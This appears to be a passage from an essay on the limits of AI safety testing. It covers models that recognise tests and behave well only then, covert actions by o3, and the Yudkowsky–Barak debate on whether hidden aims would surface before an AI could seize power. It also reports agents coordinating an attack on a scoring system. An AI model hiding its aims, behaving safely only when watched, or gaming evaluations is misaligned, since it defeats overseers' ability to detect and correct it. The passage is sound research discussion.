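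The study also trained AI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. However, the researchers found that awareness of being tested made covert actions less common, and they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from o3 recognising the tests more often after training.

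A large test can be almost worthless if the AI model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a dangerous model has a 90 percent chance of recognising a set of test prompts, and gives only harmless answers when it does. It will pass at least 90 percent of the time, and a perfectly safe model will always pass. The likelihood ratio for a pass therefore can't fall below 0.9, whether the test has 500 prompts or 5 million. A tester who initially thought the model equally likely to be dangerous or safe would still have to put the probability of danger at 47 percent or more after a pass. Kaur makes the more general point that if one decision by the model determines all its answers, they no longer count as separate pieces of evidence.

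Testers can make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from real tasks. They can also look in the AI model's reasoning for signs that it recognises the test, as Apollo did. But a more capable AI model may notice smaller differences between a test and real use, and it may recognise a test without mentioning it. The 20.6 percent figure is therefore better evidence that recognition was increasing than of how common it was.

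None of the engineering or medical cases offers a remedy for this problem. As with scale effects, testers know which way the error usually goes, since recognizing a test makes an AI model look safer than it is. But a towing tank engineer can calculate the size of the correction. To do the same, an AI tester would have to know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

### Many chances or one

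Researchers disagree about how much these failings matter. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that safety work on current AI models can't be tested in the conditions that count. They say that an AI system below a certain level of capability is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, but that a system above that level must never try, because it would succeed.

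Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, disagreed in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (Barak, 2025). He argues that AI abilities have grown continuously, that different skills will pass the human level at different times, and that developers will give AI systems longer tasks and more independence as the systems improve. If those systems tend to secretly pursue their own aims, he expects the tendency to show up in increasingly large accidents long before anyone could lose control of the world.

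The alternative seems unlikely to Barak because it requires AI systems to hide their intentions perfectly while they are still imperfect at everything else. Each generation would have to pass up its own opportunities so that a successor could act. Many copies from several companies would also have to make the same choice, and some would probably make mistakes and get caught. Barak thinks people will have many chances to make AI safe but could waste them all, so he does not expect it to be safe by default.

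Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." The points are a stage where people can observe a failure and learn from it, and a later stage where the failure kills them. However small the steps, developers eventually have to rely on methods they have tested only at the earlier stage.

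A commenter in the debate quoted an analogy from the book's online supplement. To find out whether your colleague Bob would make a good dictator, you put him in charge of a town, and he behaves well. But the townspeople are watching and can remove him, so the trial doesn't show how he would behave if he could order the army to intimidate parliament. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt in conditions they couldn't test, as with some space probes. They say that this takes a strong theory and that AI researchers lack one.

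Barak answered that the analogy leaves out the many stages in between. In reality, a series of Bobs would do the work of an intern, then a manager, then perhaps a mayor. All of them would have to seem perfectly helpful until the last one became dictator.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, described how warning signs could still disappear. AI systems might become able to hide their aims reliably at a much lower level of ability than they would need to seize power. Researchers could then study hidden aims only in systems that were bad at hiding them, and those systems might differ in important ways from the ones that were good at it. If a new training method seemed to work, researchers also couldn't tell whether it had removed the hidden aim or taught the system to hide it better. In the debate, a researcher on the Apollo study similarly predicted that the rate of observed misbehaviour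 will fall to zero by default, and that this will look like progress.

Another commenter imagined an AI system whose chance of seizing power rises by one percentage point a day, and which acts only when it believes that chance has passed some threshold. It would behave perfectly until then. A cautious developer might trick it into believing its chance was five points higher, so that it acted early and the developer could stop it. This resembles testing a bridge design in a wind tunnel at wind speeds higher than the bridge will ever face. But the system, unlike a bridge, might see through the trick, and if it did act, the developer's safeguards might fail to stop it.

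The events of 2026 support Barak's prediction of large failures well short of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents coordinated a real attack, and investigators found out and published what had happened. But the agents were apparently trying to understand a scoring system, not to seize power, and they don't seem to have been waiting for a better opportunity. The attack therefore shows little about whether a system that was waiting would reveal itself.

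Yudkowsky's narrower claim is hard to dispute. No earlier test can include a real opportunity to overpower everyone, because the earlier systems don't have one. But this doesn't establish how likely the safety methods are to fail once a system has that opportunity. As one commenter noted, a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and a new operating condition matters only if it changes something the machine depends on. If an AI system behaves well only because it expects to be caught, the opportunity would remove its reason to behave well, but it might change very little for a system with no wish to seize power. Current tests can't reliably distinguish the two.

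Barak asked what evidence from current AI systems would change his opponents' minds. One commenter suggested near-zero failure rates on safety tasks that current models can do, or a complete explanation of the inner workings of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019. The commenter said either would make him think better of the field but probably wouldn't change his overall view. Barak also named evidence that would count against his own position, such as AI systems crossing a threshold beyond which they behave completely strategically.
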